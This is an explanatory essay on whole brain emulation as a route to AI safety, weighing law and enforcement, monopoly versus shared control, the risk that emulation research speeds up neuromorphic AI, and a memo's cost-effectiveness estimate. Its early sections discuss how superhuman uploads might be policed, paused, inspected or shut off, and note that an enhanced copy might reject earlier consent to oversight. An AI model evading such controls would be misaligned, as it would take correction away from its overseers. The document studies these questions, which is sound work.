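Hanson thinks good laws matter more than shared values. In an argument that *Superintelligence 22* reproduces, he compares living among robots to choosing a country to move to. Most people would care more about whether they could prosper there, safe from theft and violence, than about how the locals answered a survey on values. He concludes that people should want capable robots that obey a law acceptable to both sides. His argument covers people who become robots, so it applies to uploads too.

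This works only if somebody can enforce the law. *3. Uploading* argues that superhuman AI would have to police enhanced uploads, and suggests two approaches. A government could ban most of the advantages of being digital, perhaps allowing only harmless ones such as backups. Or it could allow those advantages only to uploads that, for example, give up mental privacy, accept changes that make them care more about others, or live under close supervision.

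Without trustworthy AI, several safeguards could fail at about the same time, because courts, inspectors, legislators and unmodified copies all have to understand what an enhanced upload is doing, and they may not be able to once it is far cleverer than they are. The most reliable restraint is physical and has to come early. Ordinary police could cut the power to an upload that needs 25,000 chips in one building.

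These controls also depend on an upload being easy to pause, copy, inspect and alter. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) examines the ethics of creating emulated minds that would probably be vulnerable in many ways. A commenter on *3. Uploading* would accept experimenting on a captive emulation to make it safer if humanity were desperate and could not make AI safe, but admitted that this was "pretty dystopian". Such experiments could also give the upload a reason to hate the people who ran them. A volunteer might agree in advance to inspections and pauses, but a copy with ten more years of experience might not feel bound by that promise.

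Laws written for other purposes would cover part of the process. In most countries consent is no defence to killing someone, so a destructive scan of a healthy volunteer would probably be a crime, whereas a scan after legal death would not be homicide. Rules that define AI as software trained on data might not cover uploads, which would be copied from brains. A useful law would have to specify who may scan a brain, who may alter the resulting upload, and whether that upload is a person.

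### One owner or many

A monopoly on emulation would make slow enhancement much easier, because its owner would have no rivals to race. But it would also give the owner, or the first upload, the kind of lead that Bostrom feared. People who worry more about accidents than about tyranny therefore have more reason to favour central control. Sharing the technology would spread power more widely, but each additional laboratory that had it could break an agreement to go slowly.

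AI researchers have a similar disagreement. In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, an account of a workshop, Wiley (2019) reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of wise people or the public should oversee powerful AI. Goertzel preferred the public, because the corporate and military leaders who now control AI did not get their positions by being wise. Wiley was not convinced, because crowds can turn into mobs and a global majority might treat minorities badly.

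A joint project among several governments might reduce the risks of brain emulation. Each government could choose some of the people to upload, inspect the computers, and veto any structural change to the uploads. No single country would control the project, and its members would have less reason to hurry. They would still need to stop outsiders from building their own uploads, and any member could secretly copy the scans and methods for its own use.

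### Would an upload be a safer starting point than AI?

Salamon and Shulman's case for emulation begins with how much people already know about humans. Salamon argued that because emulations would behave roughly like humans, researchers could prepare more of the safeguards before the technology arrived. They could also give tested copies narrow, carefully designed roles, though she thought moral objections might prevent this.

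Salamon expected emulation to be a temporary stage, leading either to advanced AI or to a lasting halt in research. If human researchers can design advanced AI, uploaded researchers can do it faster. She thought emulation would probably improve the chances of a good outcome, partly by giving a careful leader more time. A four-year lead, about what the United States had in the race to build a nuclear bomb, would give uploads running at a thousand times human speed the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety, but only 20 years if they ran at five times human speed.

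Yudkowsky wants more capable humans for a different reason. He thinks people are not clever enough to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably want what is good for people. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, quotes him as doubting that civilisation as it stands would succeed even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real progress from bogus. According to a footnote quoted in another discussion of the update, he and his colleague Nate Soares would rather enhance human minds first, for example by uploading.

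Yudkowsky and Soares's fullest argument is about biological enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe humans as "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest share the basic social motives of everyone else. They think researchers enhanced to one or two steps beyond Einstein, without becoming superintelligent, might be able to notice their own mistakes and stop believing in plans that would not work.

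Critics reply that ordinary human values are not enough. *3. Uploading* points out that if people were aligned with one another, nobody would have invented locks or police. An AI designed to be safe would ideally have no selfish aims, which can't be expected even of a devoted parent. The essay therefore concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI and that people should solve alignment before trying uploading.

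The supporters' best answer is that their plan does not require a perfectly good person with absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares want visibly altruistic people, slow and modest enhancement, and a well-designed institution around them. They concede that worries about a power grab are reasonable, but think this problem is easier than controlling an AI whose mind nobody understands. Uploads fit their plan less well than biological people do, because uploading adds copying errors and makes further enhancement much more tempting. Also, if ordinary people cannot tell whether work on alignment is sound, they would have to take the enhanced researchers' word for it.

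Another objection, from Bostrom, is that even if uploads came first, people or uploads would probably then build more powerful AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. According to *Superintelligence 27*, his view is that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but it is unclear whether it lowers the total risk. Eth replied that most of the danger lies in the second transition, and that a team of fast, clever and ethical uploads would have a better chance than biological humans of building AI safely.

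If, for example, going straight to AI has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and uploads themselves carry a 10 per cent risk, developing uploads first reduces the total risk only if it lowers the later AI risk to below about 22 per cent. If uploads carry a 20 per cent risk, the later AI risk has to fall below 12.5 per cent. The two sides disagree about all of these numbers, and especially about how hard alignment is and how much enhancement a person can undergo before her values change.

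### Would the research speed up AI first?

A project that aimed for uploads might produce dangerous AI long before it produced a person. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the technology would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could produce a faithful upload. He expected the work to lead even earlier to neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying any particular person's brain.

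Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI would be the worst of the three. It would be harder to align than AI designed from scratch because it would be messier, and it would lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a decent person should have. He argues that safety falls as AI becomes more brain-like and rises steeply only when the copy is nearly complete. Stopping 80 per cent of the way to an upload could therefore be worse than never starting.

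Critics of emulation research focus on partial emulations, which reproduce some of the brain's mechanisms but not a whole person. A laboratory that can emulate a whole brain must already be able to emulate a piece of cortex. An AI company could enlarge that piece, train it on useful tasks, and leave out everything that made the original humane. The work would be difficult to keep secret, because it would take many people many years and a partial success would be valuable. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, already hopes to find the brain's core algorithm.

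Sandberg was less worried. At the workshop Wiley describes, he and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because researchers could copy what neurons do without understanding why the result is intelligent. But modellers don't have all the data they need, so they would probably have to test theories of learning and use machine learning to fill the gaps, and both would be useful to AI companies.

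A second reply is that AI companies are making rapid progress without copying the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that is sceptical of emulation for other reasons, estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But if the brain has nothing important left to teach AI developers, uploads may have no ability that AI lacks. Supporters would then have to argue that uploads are valuable because people can trust them rather than because they are unusually capable.

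Uploads would probably need a halt to AI development, and the spillover from neuroscience into AI might matter most during that halt. A new idea from neuroscience could let small groups make progress on AI without huge data centres, and so help to break the halt.

Some research may help uploads, or safety, more than AI. Eth favoured nanoscale probes that record inside living brains, because he thought emulation needed them and neuromorphic AI did not. Other researchers favour mapping brains, including the deep regions that produce drives such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. A map is a snapshot, so it should reveal less about how the cortex learns, which thousands of laboratory studies have already examined. Plasticity rules are a harder case, because uploads need them but AI companies are also more likely to be interested in them than in most other findings.

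### Would uploads come too late to matter?

According to the 2026 memo, uploads will probably arrive after advanced AI, cost far more for the same work, and be no more trustworthy. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they have put far more effort into designing and testing such models. Even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay good in circumstances as strange as an upload's. AI researchers could study an upload as a working example of human values, but they can already interview living people and train models on human writing.

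Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two existential-risk organisations, made a similar point at the 2019 workshop. He said that using emulation to keep up with AI was like helping horses keep up with cars. Like Bostrom, he worried that uploads might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity.

Supporters can reply that a halt to AI would give researchers time to develop uploads. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement cannot win a race against AI companies, and they want governments to shut those companies down first. Both sides therefore agree that emulation is unlikely to help unless AI stops or slows sharply. They disagree about how likely a long halt is, and whether developing uploads would be the best use of it.

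The memo gives a rough estimate of the value of funding emulation now. Its guess is that $100 million would bring uploads forward by about 0.3 months, raising the chance that they arrive before a halt collapses by about 0.3 percentage points. It gives a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees on a halt and that uploads are useful. Its assumption is that, in that case, having uploads in time would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives an overall risk reduction of 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1, or three in a million.

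If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives at about $4,200 each. This would be a good result for an ordinary charity, but the memo compares it with other ways of reducing existential risk and concludes that the money is probably better spent elsewhere. According to the memo, spending $10 million might still be worthwhile, because the first few million would do the most good, but spending $1 billion would not.

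The 1 per cent figure is the easiest to dispute. Someone who thought that a halt was likely and that alignment was impossible without cleverer humans might say 10 per cent, which would make the same $100 million ten times as valuable. But the calculation leaves out any harm the uploads might do.
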